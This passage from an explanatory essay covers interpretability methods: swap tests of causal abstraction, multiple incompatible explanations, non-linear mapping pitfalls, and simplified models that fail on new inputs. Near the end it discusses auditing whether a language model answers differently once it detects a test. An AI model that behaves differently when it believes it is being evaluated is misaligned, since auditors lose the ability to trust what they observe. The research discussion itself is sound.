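|---|---|---|
| x + y | 9 + 3 = 12 | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| x + z | 10 + 2 = 12 | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| y + z | 11 + 1 = 12 | 16 + 1 = 17 |

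The full test therefore requires that, for every pair of inputs a and a′,

C(a, with S taken from a′) = N(a, with L taken from a′),

where C is the algorithm, S is its intermediate sum, N is the network and L is the group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) likewise requires a match for every input and every intervention. With three digits from 0 to 9 there are already a million pairs, so for larger problems researchers test a sample and report the share of swaps that match.

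Swapping an intermediate value also distinguishes the two lenders. Each lender's program computes such a value for an application with an income of 60 and a debt of 30, and we can copy it into that program's calculation for A. The lender that subtracts then has a difference of 30, so it approves A. The lender with the table has a minimum income of 60, so it refuses A, whose income is 40.

Networks can fail the test. Geiger and colleagues trained two models to judge how pairs of sentences are logically related. One, based on the language model BERT, was right 88% of the time, and swaps showed that its internal steps partly matched the algorithm that had produced the correct answers. The other, an older type of network, was right 46% of the time and showed no such match. Swaps also reveal more than a search for stored information would, because a network can contain information it never uses.

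### Incompatible accounts that pass

An account that passes the test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A program can do this in several ways, such as checking for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

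The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so the researchers could search it thoroughly. They found 85 parts of it that could each do the task perfectly alone, and on average each part had more than 500 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. They also tried two algorithms in the swap test, and both passed perfectly. Together, the two algorithms fitted the network in 159 different ways.

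These counts include cases where the same algorithm fits different groups of neurons, which may matter little to someone who only wants to know which algorithm the network uses. Two different algorithms also passed, which is more troubling. Larger networks had more interpretations, with a median of 910,000 when each hidden layer had five neurons. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four tasks.

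Méloux and colleagues suggest two responses. One is to accept several accounts as long as each helps people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for an engineer, but it doesn't satisfy critics who want a step-by-step account of the process that really took place. The other is to make the test stricter, for example by requiring an account to cover every part of the network unless there is a good reason to leave it out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest account still left more than one candidate.

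It is uncertain how far this applies to large models, which Méloux and colleagues couldn't search exhaustively. They did find 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

The test also depends on how researchers translate between the network's activity and the algorithm's values. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, if any translation is allowed, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. One assumption is that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input. A complicated enough translation can then use that information to work out the algorithm's answer and produce whatever activity makes the network output it, so the match is no evidence of how the network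 normally works.

Their experiments went further than the theorem. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With a flexible translation, a simple algorithm for this task perfectly matched untrained models with random parameters, which couldn't do the task.

The usual defence is to allow only linear translations, which just rotate the network's activity. In the same experiments, a linear translation came close to a perfect match only for a fully trained model, and the match improved roughly as the model learned the task. But some networks seem to store information in non-linear ways, which a linear translation could miss. Sutter and colleagues recommend the restriction only when researchers have reason to think the information they want is stored linearly.

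Another safeguard is to test the translation on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible translation on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed, which suggests it had learned details of particular names instead of a general method in the network. This kind of test wouldn't have caught every mistake, though, because the perfect matches with untrained models were also found on examples left out of the fitting.

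Researchers also dispute whether an intervention can create the effect it seems to discover. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that changing a network's activity may switch on pathways that are normally dormant, and they called the result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They also blamed the illusions seen in practice on how Makelov's team trained and tested its method.

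### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A simplified account of a network's internal steps can also be right on familiar inputs and wrong elsewhere, as the surrogate was with A and B. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to match opening and closing brackets. They then simplified the part of each model that finds the matching bracket, so that it used as few as 4 numbers for each position instead of 32.

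On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original still got almost everything right, but the simplified version often gave different answers. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated the original. A different simplification, which made the model focus on one bracket at a time, did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets, so it would have led people to overestimate the original.

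A similar gap appeared in models trained to complete Java code. Simplifying one component that helps copy words from earlier in the code reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other programming languages.

Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help. But Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can be important in unusual cases and still contribute so little to the model's overall activity that the simplification drops it. They studied small models and simplified one component at a time, and they suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger errors. Anthropic's team hoped to reduce the problem by training on varied text and matching every layer, but it remains, as the disguised malware request shows.

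This matters most to people who want to use traces for safety, because they often want to know what a model will do in situations nobody has tested.

### Questions that need internal evidence

Whether an auditor needs to look inside a model depends on the question.

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Would the lender have approved A with an income of £45,000? | One run of the model |
| Would Alice have got the loan if only her recorded gender had been different? | One run of the model |
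| Would any smaller rise in income have been enough? | Runs at every smaller amount, or a proof about the model |
| Does the program subtract, or look up a minimum income? | Internal evidence |
| Which of B's two failed conditions led the program to refuse? | Internal evidence |
| Does a language model answer differently because it has detected a test? | Possibly internal evidence, checked by intervention |

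For the first two questions, a trace would not make the answer more truthful. Using an attribution graph to predict the result, instead of running the model, could even make the answer less reliable. The question about a smaller rise isn't about the model's steps either, but a proof of the answer may still have to use them, as the exact search method MACE does.

B's question is what actually caused the refusal. For a rule with two conditions, an engineer can find the answer by reading the code. For a large network, a graph can suggest an answer and interventions on the original model can support it, but a different explanation might pass the same tests.

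An auditor could investigate whether a language model has detected a test by finding features that become active during tests, suppressing them, and seeing whether the answers change. The auditor would first have to identify those features correctly. Even for addition, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled many features when they relied only on examples of text that activated those features. They found the mistakes because they could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. An auditor could not do an exhaustive check like this for test detection, because nobody has a complete list of the situations that a language model might take for a test.
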